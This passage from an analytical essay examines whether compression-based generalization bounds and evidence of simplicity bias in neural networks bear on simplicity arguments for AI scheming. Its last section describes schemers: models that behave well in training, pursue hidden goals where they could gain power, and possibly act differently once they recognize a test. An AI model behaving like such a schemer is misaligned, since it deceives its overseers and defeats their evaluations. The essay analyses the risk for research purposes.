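The flat line doesn't show that the network has learned a fixed rule either. A defender of the bounds could argue that it does, because the description of a fixed rule should not get longer as examples accumulate. But each test fixed the number of directions, and the files nearly fill the space that this number allows, so their length could hardly have changed. When Lotfi and colleagues chose the number of directions separately for each dataset, the best setting was 1,000 for MNIST, 3,500 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000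 for CIFAR-100. The description length therefore rises with the difficulty of the task, but this is because the researchers searched for the best bound. Nothing in the audit or the original experiments shows that gradient descent makes this adjustment.

Zhang and Louis answer three objections to their general approach. The first is that optimizers affect which function a network learns, so a good measure should react to them. They agree, but say a measure should not change greatly when the predictions and error rate stay the same. They prove that such cases exist. In networks that rescale their internal signals at each layer, raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting another setting to match makes the weights grow enormously, while the network computes the same function at every step. Some of the measures they tested then rise by many orders of magnitude.

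Zhang and Louis report that they still found reversals when they included corrected versions of the cruder measures, such as those that account for the scale of the weights. They describe the audit as "a bar to clear, not a dismissal of the enterprise".

The third objection concerns the bound that Zhang and Louis use as a benchmark, which is calculated from the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data. The bound ranks the datasets correctly by difficulty, but they compute it with a Gaussian process, a mathematical stand-in for a very wide network, so it cannot reflect any effect of the optimizer. Critics could say that it is stable only because it omits things that matter. Zhang and Louis accept the limitation and call the bound a tool for calibration. Stability alone is not enough, because a plain count of the weights gets a perfect score on their index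 of stability even though it is the same for a network that has learned to recognize digits and one that has memorized random labels.

None of these objections is specific to compression bounds. The most relevant defence comes from Lotfi and colleagues, who think their compression is unlikely to be close to the theoretical limit. A better method might produce a short file for a network with almost no training error. That would answer the objection about training error, but it would not show how often training finds such networks.

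### Data, architecture or optimizer

If trained networks are compressible, the cause might be the data, the architecture or the optimizer. Compressibility would reflect a preference of the learning method only if the architecture or the optimizer contributed to it.

The comparison of stochastic with full-batch training, which uses no random batches, tests one feature of the optimizer, its noise. Lotfi and colleagues found almost no difference for MNIST and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their appendix adds a second CIFAR-10 network and full-batch runs with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights:

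| Dataset and network | Stochastic training (%) | Full-batch training, best to worst (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 11.6 | 11.2 to 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.7 | 75.3 to 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 58.2 | 61.4 to 65.8 |

Retraining a network from scratch and recalculating its bound changes the bound by about half a point, so the small differences on MNIST and for the ResNet-18 mean little. The gap for the small convolutional network, which has the best CIFAR-10 guarantee, is at least three points, too large to explain this way. But it may not come from the noise in stochastic training, because the two kinds of training also differed in other ways. The paper's appendix lists 500 passes through the data with the Adam optimizer for the stochastic runs, and 3,000 passes with higher learning rates and a limit on the size of each gradient for the full-batch runs.

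The guarantees show that compressed networks can generalize without this noise. They cannot show whether the noise makes ordinary networks simpler, because training with and without it used the same restricted set of directions and the same limit on file size. Full-batch training is still gradient descent from a random starting point, so the comparison leaves open whether gradient descent itself favours short descriptions.

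The evidence about architecture is more direct. Besides shuffling pixels, Lotfi and colleagues compared two networks of about 1.45 million weights each, one with built-in rotational symmetry. On 12,000 randomly rotated digits, the symmetric network was more compressible and had a tighter bound. On ordinary upright digits, its advantage disappeared. So how far a network can be compressed depends on how well its architecture matches the data.

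The role of the data is the best established. Lotfi and colleagues used networks to compress the CIFAR-10 training labels, and the best one reduced them from 20.3 KB to 8.6 KB, including the network itself. Almost certainly, no network or optimizer could have done this with random labels. The bounds therefore mainly measure how much structure in the data a given architecture can express briefly.

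### Simple classes and simple models

Two papers also prove general limits on what a bound can explain. Nagarajan and Kolter's *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) constructs examples in which gradient descent finds classifiers that generalize well. It proves that in these examples, any bound on the gap between training error and true error is nearly vacuous if it must hold for every classifier that gradient descent might return. *Fantastic generalization measures are nowhere to be found* (Gastpar and colleagues, 2023) proves that if a network is large enough to fit almost anything, no bound calculated only from the training data and the learned network can be close to the true error for every possible source of data.

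Gastpar and colleagues base their result on the idea that two different sources could have produced the same training set. The network might be right about new examples from one source and wrong about most from the other. The formula gives the same number for both, so it must be far off for at least one. This is consistent with the nonvacuous compression bounds, which are informative for some sources of data and vacuous for others. A bound can therefore be tight only for suitable kinds of data, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the data's source explicitly.

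Sterkenburg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of science. They distinguish a simple class of models from a simple model. Classical learning theory gives guarantees for classes that are too limited to fit arbitrary labels, and they accept this as a legitimate form of Occam's razor. But the individual members of such a class can be arbitrarily complicated. For example, a list of 1,000 classifiers written down in advance adds ln 1,000, or about 7, to the numerator of the bound, whether its members are one-line programs or huge tables of random answers.

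Conversely, a class with a very short definition can still be very flexible. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number, α. With the right α, the wave oscillates fast enough to match any labelling of an arbitrarily large set of suitably placed points.

Recent explanations of deep learning appeal to the simplicity of individual models instead. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, researchers who offer these explanations identify some preference in training, call it a preference for simplicity, and assume that such a preference leads to good generalization. That assumption needs support, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that provides it. In their view, these explanations rely on the word "simplicity" where earlier ones relied on a theorem.

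Compression bounds apply to an individual network and improve as its description gets shorter, so they look like a counterexample. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that these bounds depend on a prior and are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under that prior. The link between simplicity and generalization therefore "runs through an assumption about the learning problem". Lotfi and colleagues make this assumption themselves when they refer to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data.

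The way Lotfi and colleagues built their networks supports part of this reply. Once they fix 3,500 directions and seven levels, every network in the family gets nearly the same penalty, essentially the logarithm of the number of networks in the family. The guarantee then depends on the size of the family, as in the classical theory. A preference for simplicity enters only when they choose among families of different sizes.

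Choosing among families in this way is a classical method called structural risk minimization, which accepts a somewhat higher training error in return for a smaller class. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that Wilson's version of the bound is essentially this method with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, and they ask whether it isn't just regularization, that is, trading some fit to the data for simplicity. The random-label experiments raised the different question of how training selects among networks that fit the data perfectly. The compressed CIFAR-10 network had a training error of about 30 percent, so its guarantee does not explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly also generalize.

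In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) defends structural risk minimization but stresses that its guarantees depend on how we divide the hypotheses into classes and weight them. Sterkenburg discusses a comparison by Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues (2022) between a method that favours the simpler of two classes and one that treats both alike. The first method has the better guarantee if the truth lies in the simple class and the worse one if it lies in the complex class. We cannot know beforehand from theory which class contains the truth.

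### Structure in the data

Defenders of the bounds have a good answer to part of this argument. Researchers do not have to assume the data are structured, because they can try to find a short network that fits. If they succeed, the guarantee follows without any further assumption. If the data have no structure, the attempt fails, as it did when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels. So researchers need the assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues identify to predict that a bound will be tight, but not to rely on the bound once it has been calculated.

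Their point about the prior still stands, since the same theorem would give tighter bounds for hypotheses with any other property that the prior favoured. We therefore cannot conclude that networks are simple just because both they and simple hypotheses generalize. A preference for some other property that suits real data would also lead to good generalization.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider why real datasets might reward a preference for simplicity:

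- The world itself may be simple. They think this assumes too much, and that we cannot use the success of machine learning as evidence for it if we also want it to explain that success.
- People may create some of the structure when they collect, select and classify data. This seems more plausible for a curated set of labelled photographs than for text gathered from the internet.
- The assumption may hold only in particular fields. They cite Batterman and Woodward (2025), who argue that natural images have characteristic statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite work by Teney and colleagues, who argue that a simplicity bias suits image classification but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

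The last suggestion seems to conflict with an experiment by Goldblum and colleagues, who turned tables into images and found that a small convolutional network classified them well. The two may be compatible, because a network can do well on some tables without having the best bias for tables in general.

Structure in the data explains why short solutions exist, but not why training finds them, since long solutions also fit the data. A large network could classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly and give patternless answers to all other images. Something in the architecture or the training method must make that outcome rare. It could be a preference for short programs, but a preference for functions that vary slowly, or for functions that many different weight settings produce, might exclude the same bad solutions. Shuffling the labels does not help us decide between these possibilities.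 Random labels have no short solution for training to prefer, so a network that fits them will be hard to compress whatever its bias.

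## Whether training favours short programs: evidence other than the bounds

Researchers can study the architecture apart from the data and the training algorithm by filling a network with random weights, recording which function it computes, and repeating this millions of times. The frequencies of the functions estimate the function-space prior. An architecture with no bias toward particular functions would produce every function about equally often.

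### What random networks compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), applied this method to functions small enough to study in full. A Boolean function of seven inputs takes seven zeros or ones and returns a zero or one. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a list of 128 answers describes the whole function, and there are 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, such lists. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times. Simple functions kept recurring, whereas if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice.

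Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so they estimated the complexity of each list with a Lempel–Ziv method. Methods of this family also compress zip files, and they give low values to lists that repeat earlier stretches of themselves. The probability of a function f stays below a ceiling that falls exponentially as this estimate, K̃(f), rises:

P(f) ≲ 2<sup>−aK̃(f) + b</sup>

The constants a and b are the same for every function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had found this pattern in 2018 for networks of ReLU units, which are very common, and it hardly depended on how they drew the weights. The formula gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so it implies that complex functions are rare, but a simple function can be rare too.

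A preference for simple functions has to be very strong to matter, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2<sup>K</sup>, so there are about 2<sup>50</sup> times as many with complexity 100 as with complexity 50. If each function with complexity 100 is 2<sup>50</sup> times less likely than each one with complexity 50, the two groups are equally likely overall. Mingard and colleagues found almost exactly this balance in networks with ordinary settings. If each function's probability fell only as 2<sup>−0.8K</sup>, functions with complexity 100 would come up about a thousand times as often as those with complexity 50.

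### Weakening the preference

Earlier studies had found the preference but could not vary it much, so the networks' success might have been due to some other property. Mingard and colleagues varied the preference by using tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. If the random starting weights are small, similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers, which physicists call the ordered regime. If the weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and similar inputs end up with unrelated outputs. This is called the chaotic regime. The architecture is the same in both regimes, and only the spread of the starting weights differs.

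The chaotic network was still biased toward simple functions. Its simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times as likely as the average function. But complex functions outnumbered simple ones by so much that functions drawn at random from the network were usually complex.

They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. For each of three target functions, they trained from 1,000 random starting points until the network made no training errors. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any given 64 labels, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. The ordered network did far better than the chaotic one when the target was simple. Its most frequent solution was usually simpler than the target, while the chaotic network usually found solutions more complex than the target. The ordered network's advantage shrank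 as the targets became more complex, and both versions did badly on very complex targets.

In another test, they discarded every solution above a chosen complexity limit. The error of the learner that picks at random rose steadily as they raised the limit above the target's complexity, because more wrong functions became available. The ordered network's error hardly changed, because it rarely found the complex functions anyway.

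### Predicting what training finds

These results suggest that one could predict the outcome of training from the prior and the data alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. If it is wrong on 10 percent of inputs, it fits 64 examples about once in 850 training sets. If it is wrong on 2 percent, it fits them about a quarter of the time. Mingard and colleagues averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior:

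share of solutions with complexity K ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

The first factor comes from random weights and the second from the data, and neither depends on gradient descent. The formula still predicted the main features of trained networks' behaviour for all three targets, several training set sizes and both regimes. On this task, then, training behaved much like drawing random networks until one fits the data. They cite a 2021 comparison that found the same, to a first approximation, for many datasets and architectures.

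This is better evidence about training than the compression bounds are, because nobody restricted these networks to compressible solutions. It also shows that weakening the preference for simplicity makes generalization worse.

### Larger networks and other measures of complexity

Seven-input functions are very different from images or text. Mingard and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks with 200 units per layer and training sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images. Errors again rose as they moved the networks further into the chaotic regime. These systems were too big for the calculation that had predicted the Boolean results, so the case for images rests on the similarity between the image and Boolean error patterns.

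For MNIST they also had to change the measure of complexity to the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. A function scores high if small changes to an input often change the answer. The image results therefore support a preference for slowly varying functions, the kind Belrose had in mind, at least as well as they support one for short programs.

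The Boolean results have a different weakness. The functions are so small that Kolmogorov complexity does not rank them until someone picks a programming language. A program can always print all 128 answers, so no function needs a program much longer than 128 bits, and the length of the shortest program can differ by more than that between reasonable languages. The Lempel–Ziv ranking is well defined, but it captures repetition rather than every pattern a program could use. Other measures gave similar results, which makes the finding more robust, but they are also rough measures of regularity.

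Mingard and colleagues claim only to explain why very flexible networks generalize at all. They expect training to add further preferences, which they think probably account for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4. Their evidence for a strong preference for simplicity is good in small networks, but it does not show how much of a frontier model's behaviour this preference explains.

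### Why narrow networks take up more of weight space

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues prove in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) that random weights favour one kind of simple function. They analyse Guess and Check, a procedure that draws random networks until one fits every training example. In small experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2023), networks found this way generalized as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

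Suppose a narrow "teacher" network produces the correct labels, and we draw a much wider "student" network at random. The student computes the teacher's function whenever some of its units copy the teacher's and the rest have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the remaining units can then take any value. Each free weight multiplies the number of weight settings that compute the same function, so a function that needs few units takes up a disproportionate share of weight space.

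For example, suppose a teacher has 100 inputs and 5 hidden units, a student has 1,000 hidden units, and each weight has 16 allowed values. The student has 101,000 weights, which take 404,000 bits to list. Fixing 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, or 6,000 bits, is enough to reproduce the teacher. The teacher's function therefore occupies a share p of at least 2<sup>−6,000</sup> of the student's weight space.

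On average, at most 1/p draws are needed before one fits the data, a point that *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) also makes. Guess and Check thus chooses from a list of roughly 1/p networks drawn without looking at the data, and the union bound applies to that list. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

(ln 1/p + 3 ln 2/δ) / ε

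In this example, an error below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence requires about 83,000 training samples. If all 404,000 bits counted, it would require about 5.6 million.

The theorem describes what Guess and Check would select, so it applies to gradient descent only to the extent that the two behave alike. It also assumes that a narrow teacher network exists. Narrowness is related to brevity, but a narrow network whose weights have no pattern has no short program. Ebtekar and colleagues, who cite the theorem to support their own view, say it is still unknown whether weight space favours all short programs.

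### Solutions that are simple but not short

Random weights favour functions that take up a large share of weight space. A short solution can do this because it uses few weights and leaves the others free. A solution can also take up more space if it tolerates errors in the weights it uses.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes this notion of size precise. Take a solution and count the weight settings around it whose loss is higher by no more than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as

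volume ∝ ε<sup>λ</sup>

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If d weights must all take exact values, λ is d/2. If some can vary without affecting the output, or if their errors partly cancel, λ is smaller and the region is larger. For a Bayesian learner, which weights every solution by its prior probability and its fit, λ measures complexity. With n training examples, lowering λ by 1 multiplies the odds of a solution by about n.

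Error correction can matter more than brevity. Suppose a solution uses ten weights, and an error in any of them changes the output in proportion to the error's size. The loss grows as the sum of the squared errors, so λ is 5. Now add a checking mechanism that uses three more weights, and suppose the output is affected only if the checker and at least one of the ten weights are both wrong. The loss then grows as the product of two sums of squares, one for the checker and one for the ten weights. Getting only the three checker weights right keeps this product small, so λ falls to 1.5. For ε = 10<sup>−4</sup>, and leaving out constant factors, the volume rises from 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup>. The second solution would take longer to write as a program, but randomly chosen weights are far more likely to produce it.

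*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals 2025) connects this theory to compression by extending the minimum description length principle, which favours models that compress the data, to neural networks. It proves that there is a code whose excess length depends on the local learning coefficient, so a solution that takes up a large volume has a short description in that code. Like "bits back", the code uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision. It does not measure the length of the algorithm written out as a program, which is the length Hubinger's argument about scheming relies on. Evidence that training favours large regions of weight space would therefore not be enough to support that argument.

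### Small weights, small circuits and short programs

Other theorems start from the size of the weights. Developers often penalize large weights through weight decay, which tends to improve generalization. If networks with small weights computed functions with short descriptions, weight decay would favour those functions.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proves a relation of this kind for circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. It applies to ResNets, a common architecture in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. The basic idea uses the sum

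R = Σ |θ<sub>i</sub>| × (effect on the output of changing θ<sub>i</sub>)

over all weights θ<sub>i</sub>. If R is small, we can delete most of the connections at random, rescale the rest, and change the output by only a small amount ε. About R²/ε² connections remain, however large the network was. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections. The full proof uses a more complicated version of R, and it also runs the other way, turning small circuits into ResNets with small R.

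The two directions do not match exactly. Minimizing R guarantees a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size, so where 1,000 gates would do, the result might have a million. R also depends on how smoothly the output varies with the input, so it measures a mix of smoothness and circuit size. A small circuit also differs from a short program, because a circuit cannot loop. Jacot notes that looking for small circuits works less well when a computation takes much longer to run than to describe.

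The work also offers a reason to hope that gradient descent could find such circuits. Finding the smallest circuit that fits some data is a very hard search problem. But Jacot proves that the problem becomes almost convex for functions that are hard enough to approximate, where halving the error makes the circuit more than four times as large. A convex problem has no poor local minima in which gradient descent could get stuck. However, this near-convexity is a property of the set of functions, and Jacot leaves a proof that gradient descent reaches an approximate solution to future work. The theorem therefore concerns what ResNets can represent with a small R and what minimizing R would select, but ordinary training may not minimize R.

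Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, goes from circuits to programs. The networks in this proof apply the same layer repeatedly and have a memory that can grow without limit, so they can run any program. Each weight is a multiple of some fixed step δ. For a function f with a long shortest program, the smallest weights that compute it satisfy

smallest Σ|θ<sub>i</sub>|<sup>p</sup> / δ<sup>p</sup> ≈ K(f) / log<sub>2</sub> K(f)

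With p = 2, the sum is the one that weight decay usually penalizes. The proof has two halves:

1. To turn a network into a program, list its non-zero weights. If there are N of them, each needs about log<sub>2</sub> N bits to say where it is and a few more for its value.
2. To turn a program into a network, store the program's bits in the pattern of which weights are zero, and add a small fixed mechanism that reads and runs them.

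In both halves, each non-zero weight carries a logarithmic number of bits, which is why the formula divides by log<sub>2</sub> K(f). A million-bit program would need a sum of about 50,000, although the formula is exact only in the limit of very long programs.

It follows that finding the lowest possible value of the training loss plus a weight penalty of the right strength would compress the data about as well as the best combination of a program and a list of its errors. Musat points out that this result does not cover what happens during training.

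Musat also asked whether random weights in these looped networks yield an Occam prior, as the experiments on Boolean functions might suggest. The partial answer is discouraging for weights drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit as the network grows, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If that number stays finite, almost no network produces any output. In the first case, the functions that appear most often might still have short programs, but nobody has shown that they do. So the theorem about the smallest weights does not explain the experiments with random weights.

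### When training rewards short descriptions directly

If ordinary optimizers tend to find short programs, they should do so most easily when the objective explicitly rewards brevity. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built such an objective for transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. It is the number of bits needed to describe the weights plus the number needed to correct the model's predictions. They prove that its minimum approaches the best possible compression of any dataset, up to a constant, as the transformer gets more layers and memory.

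They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A one-line program solves parity for strings of any length. Shaw and colleagues also wrote such a solution by hand and used a compiler to turn it into transformer weights, so they knew that a good solution existed. They then compared three transformers:

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy on longer strings (%) |
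|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | – | 100 | 56.4 |
| Random | Short description | 2,800,000 | 100 | 60.4 |
| Written by hand | Short description | 870 | 100 | 100 |

As intended, the objective gave the handwritten solution by far the best score. But training from random weights produced a solution that had a description more than 3,000 times as long and did little better than guessing on longer strings. The same difficulty appeared in a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. Shaw and colleagues suspect that one cause is how the code for the weights developed during training. A short description requires the weights to cluster around several distinct values, but the optimizer produced a single broad cluster.

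This result is evidence that training does not strongly favour short programs. It covers only small networks, two simple tasks and one objective, and a better optimizer might succeed. Still, the transformer trained with the ordinary objective also fitted its training data perfectly without finding the one-line rule.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

Jacot describes deep learning as a search for the simplest algorithm that fits the data. On this view, it is a form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from examples of what it should do. Some evidence favours this view. Musat cites studies of small networks learning modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, and in these studies weight decay led to compact and general representations. In grokking, too, weight decay can move a network from memorized answers to a general rule. Shaw and colleagues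 note that preferring shorter programs also works well when a computer searches through actual programs.

Belrose's objection that deep learning adjusts a circuit of fixed size also applies to this view. The theorems on small circuits and looped networks partly answer it by showing that weights can encode algorithms efficiently, but they don't explain how training finds such weights. A program synthesizer can try candidates in order of length, while gradient descent has to improve the network in small steps.

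Sparse parity is much harder to learn by gradient descent than its short description would suggest. Suppose the label is the parity of 10 out of 100 input bits, and the learner does not know which 10. There are about 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> possible choices, so 44 bits are enough to name the right one. A random example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so a learner that could check every choice would almost always need no more than about 50 examples. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a proof by Shoshani and Shamir that networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent fail on fixed parities, with a difficulty that grows exponentially in the number of relevant bits. It also cites a proof that two-layer networks can learn sparse parity, but with a number of examples that matches a known lower bound for a broad class of methods similar to gradient descent.

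One can reply that parity is unusual, because any nine of the ten relevant bits reveal nothing about the answer. A partly correct solution therefore does no better than guessing, whereas partial progress on real tasks often reduces error. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the claim to one about short programs that training can reach through a series of improvements. Two programs of the same length could then have very different chances of being learned.

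A strong bias toward simplicity can also hurt learning. *Sometimes less is more* cites work in which transformers were so strongly biased toward simple functions that they failed to learn from certain noisy datasets researchers constructed.

### Solomonoff induction as a model of deep learning

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success cannot justify a learner's initial bias, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem. They propose Solomonoff induction as the initial bias, relative to an "information vantage point", which means everything already available to the learner. A program counts as short if it is short given access to that information. For instance, the full text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command that downloads it is short for anyone with an internet connection.

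This answers part of the complaint that simplicity depends on the choice of language, because every language we already know belongs to the vantage point. Their main theorem compares the ideal predictor with any rival. Apart from a constant,

extra loss of the ideal predictor ≤ information about the data in the rival's code that the vantage point lacks

Loss is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the predictions. A rival whose loss is 1,000 bits lower must therefore contain roughly 1,000 bits of information about the data that we did not have. It has also been proved that no short program can create such information, so we cannot count on building the rival ourselves.

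The theorem describes an ideal with unlimited computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues separately claim that frontier AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, and they call the evidence preliminary. They cite the experiments on random networks and the theorems on narrow networks and small circuits, and add that models which write out their reasoning are getting closer to being able to run any program. They also cite Grau-Moya and coauthors, who trained a network on the output of random programs until it approximated Solomonoff induction on new sequences. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that many functions fit the same training data but differ on new sequences, so the data cannot fully explain this success and the network must already have had a suitable bias.

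Sterkenburg doubts that describing a learner as an approximation of Solomonoff induction explains anything. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and limits on its running time so that the method counts as an approximation, so the description would fit bad learners as well as good ones. The ideal predictor's guarantee also comes from giving every computable hypothesis some weight. One can define the same predictors without mentioning short descriptions, so it is unclear what the preference for simplicity contributes.

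No practical approximation can keep the guarantee either. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that it never learns by computing its prediction at each step and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is itself computable. Every real learner therefore works for some kinds of data and fails for others, and Sterkenburg thinks researchers should find out which. He calls the bias that Mingard and colleagues measured interesting and possibly significant, but thinks it can only be the starting point of an explanation. He does not find it useful to treat their Lempel–Ziv prior as a stand-in for a universal one.

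The vantage point only partly answers this criticism. It gives a reason to prefer some description languages over others, and the theorem shows why a learner would want to come close to the ideal. But if we may choose the vantage point after seeing the network, we can include the network in it, and then any network has a short description. Testing the claim would require fixing the vantage point first, deriving how likely each function should be, and comparing the result with what real networks do. Mingard and colleagues made such a comparison for lists of 128 bits, using a compression method in place of the ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues cite no such comparison for a frontier model, and they call for research on the extent to which successful architectures have a nearly universal bias before they see any data.

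## Whether compressibility reveals which goal a network has learned

Even if training favours short programs, it may not favour short goals. Neither the training error nor the file size in a compression bound isolates the part of a network that determines its goal, if there is such a part.

### What the guarantees cover

Every compression bound limits the average error on new data from the same source as the training data. A schemer by definition behaves well in training, so its training error is low, and the bound guarantees that its error will stay low on similar data. But the schemer is dangerous in situations where it could gain power, and these may come from a different source or be too rare to affect the average much. If a model behaved badly on one input in a million, its average error would rise by only 0.0001 percentage points.

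Networks that perform equally well in training can also respond differently to new kinds of input. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that many settings of the weights can reach the same low loss while computing their outputs in essentially different ways. The paper concludes that testing behaviour is not enough to show that a widely deployed system is safe, and that researchers also need to understand its internal structure. A compression bound takes account of that structure only through the length of the compressed file.

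The token-level bound for large language models covers even less. It limits the quantity

(1/m) Σ E[ −log<sub>2</sub> p(X<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>&lt;i</sub>) ]

Here x<sub>&lt;i</sub> is the text that precedes the i-th of m training tokens, and X<sub>i</sub> is a newly drawn token in that position. Lotfi and colleagues state that the bound does not apply to contexts that differ from those in the training text. Almost every conversation after deployment is such a context.

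They argue that the quantity is still informative, because a model cannot do well just by remembering which token came next. The next token is often hard to predict even when the context is familiar, especially at the start of a sentence. They estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to draw the new tokens, and found a correlation of about 98 percent with the models' average accuracy on other tasks. The quantity therefore seems to track general ability. But a schemer can be just as able as a faithful model, so a measure of ability cannot distinguish between them.

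The guarantees can get worse when developers make a model more useful, because the loss in the bound measures only how well the model predicts text. Lotfi and colleagues found weaker guarantees for the chat versions of LLaMA2 than for the original models, and concluded that training for dialogue had harmed next-token prediction.

Zhu and colleagues do prove a guarantee for data from a different source, but it requires a labelled sample from that source. Suppose we test a model on m′ new problems, with n′ attempts at each. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

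accuracy on the new source ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n′) × √[ ln(2/δ) / 2m′ ]

Compressed size does not appear in this formula. The model was already fixed when the researchers drew the new sample, so the proof does not need a union bound over other models. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts at each and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points for a model of any size.

Zhu and colleagues used this formula to test each of their four compressed students in the other three areas. The student trained on mathematics had a guaranteed accuracy above the base model's measured accuracy in all three, by almost 26 points in general knowledge. The student trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy in mathematics about 4 points below the base model's measured accuracy. The two updates are almost equally long, at 7,726 and 7,987 bits, so their length did not predict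 this difference in transfer.

To use such a guarantee against scheming, we would need a sample of the situations in which a schemer would act on its real goal, and a reliable way to judge what it did. If the model behaved well because it recognized the test, the sample would not represent those situations.

### How little a goal changes the bound

A rough calculation, which does not come from any of the papers, shows how little the length of a goal matters to a bound for a large language model. Take a model with 7 billion weights, stored at 2 bits each, or 14 billion bits in total. With 1.2 trillion training tokens, the simple formula gives a penalty of

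√[ 14 × 10<sup>9</sup> × ln 2 / (2 × 1.2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ] ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percentage points. Now suppose that a second model predicts the training text equally well but has a goal that takes 1,000 more bits to describe. Its penalty is larger by about two billionths.

Lotfi and colleagues give the guarantee for such a model as 47.50 percent. Changing that figure by 0.01 percentage points would require a goal that takes about 44 million more bits to encode. This is 5.5 megabytes, roughly the size of Shakespeare's complete works in plain text. For practical purposes, a schemer and a faithful model with the same training error therefore get the same guarantee.

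Comparing the two files directly would not help either, because technical choices affect the measured length far more than any plausible goal does. For example, storing each weight in 3 bits instead of 2 would add 7 billion bits. The figure of 14 billion bits is also nominal, because Lotfi and colleagues measured file sizes after compressing the rounded weights with gzip, an ordinary compression program.

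Bounds for additional training are more sensitive, because the file describes only what changed. In the mathematics experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which used 456,285 training problems, the update takes 7,726 bits. Another 1,000 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by about half a percentage point. That drop would be noticeable, but it would show only the update's length, not which goal the update gave the model.

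### Why a thousand bits could still matter

The length of a goal still matters. Under a true Occam prior, a model whose description is 1,000 bits shorter is 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>, times as probable before training. This difference barely changes the bound because the bound takes the logarithm of the prior probability and divides it by the number of training tokens.

A Bayesian learner with an Occam prior scores each model by adding its length to the length of the training data when encoded with the model's predictions. If two models predict the data equally well and one is 1,000 bits shorter, the learner favours the shorter one by 1,000 bits, no matter how much data there is. Simplicity arguments for scheming assume this situation.

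However, the match would have to be extremely close. Spread over 1.2 trillion tokens, 1,000 bits is less than a billionth of a bit per token, so a schemer would lose its advantage if its predictions were worse by that much on average. Carlsmith suspects that a schemer's extra reasoning puts it at some disadvantage, and here even a tiny one would be enough to cancel the 1,000 bits. If scheming slightly improved a model's score instead, the difference could favour the schemer.

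The fact that the bound does not cover goals is therefore not evidence for or against the argument from short goals. That argument depends on a strong Occam prior over the algorithms that large networks learn, and the best evidence for such a prior comes from much smaller networks.

### The length of a goal given everything else

What matters for the argument is how many bits a goal adds to a network that already knows a great deal. Description lengths obey a simple rule, apart from a small correction:

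length of the network ≈ length of everything except the goal + length of the goal given everything else

A compression bound uses an upper limit on the description length of the whole network. The argument for scheming concerns how many bits the goal adds to that description. The description can be very long because the network contains a lot of knowledge, even if its goal adds only a few bits.

Carlsmith's toy picture of a goal as a pointer to a concept shows how small the last term could be. Suppose a model stores pleasure as its 15th concept and *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, as its 125,355th. The model may need thousands of weights to represent *wabi-sabi*, but once it has both concepts, specifying which to pursue takes about 4 bits for pleasure and 17 for *wabi-sabi*.

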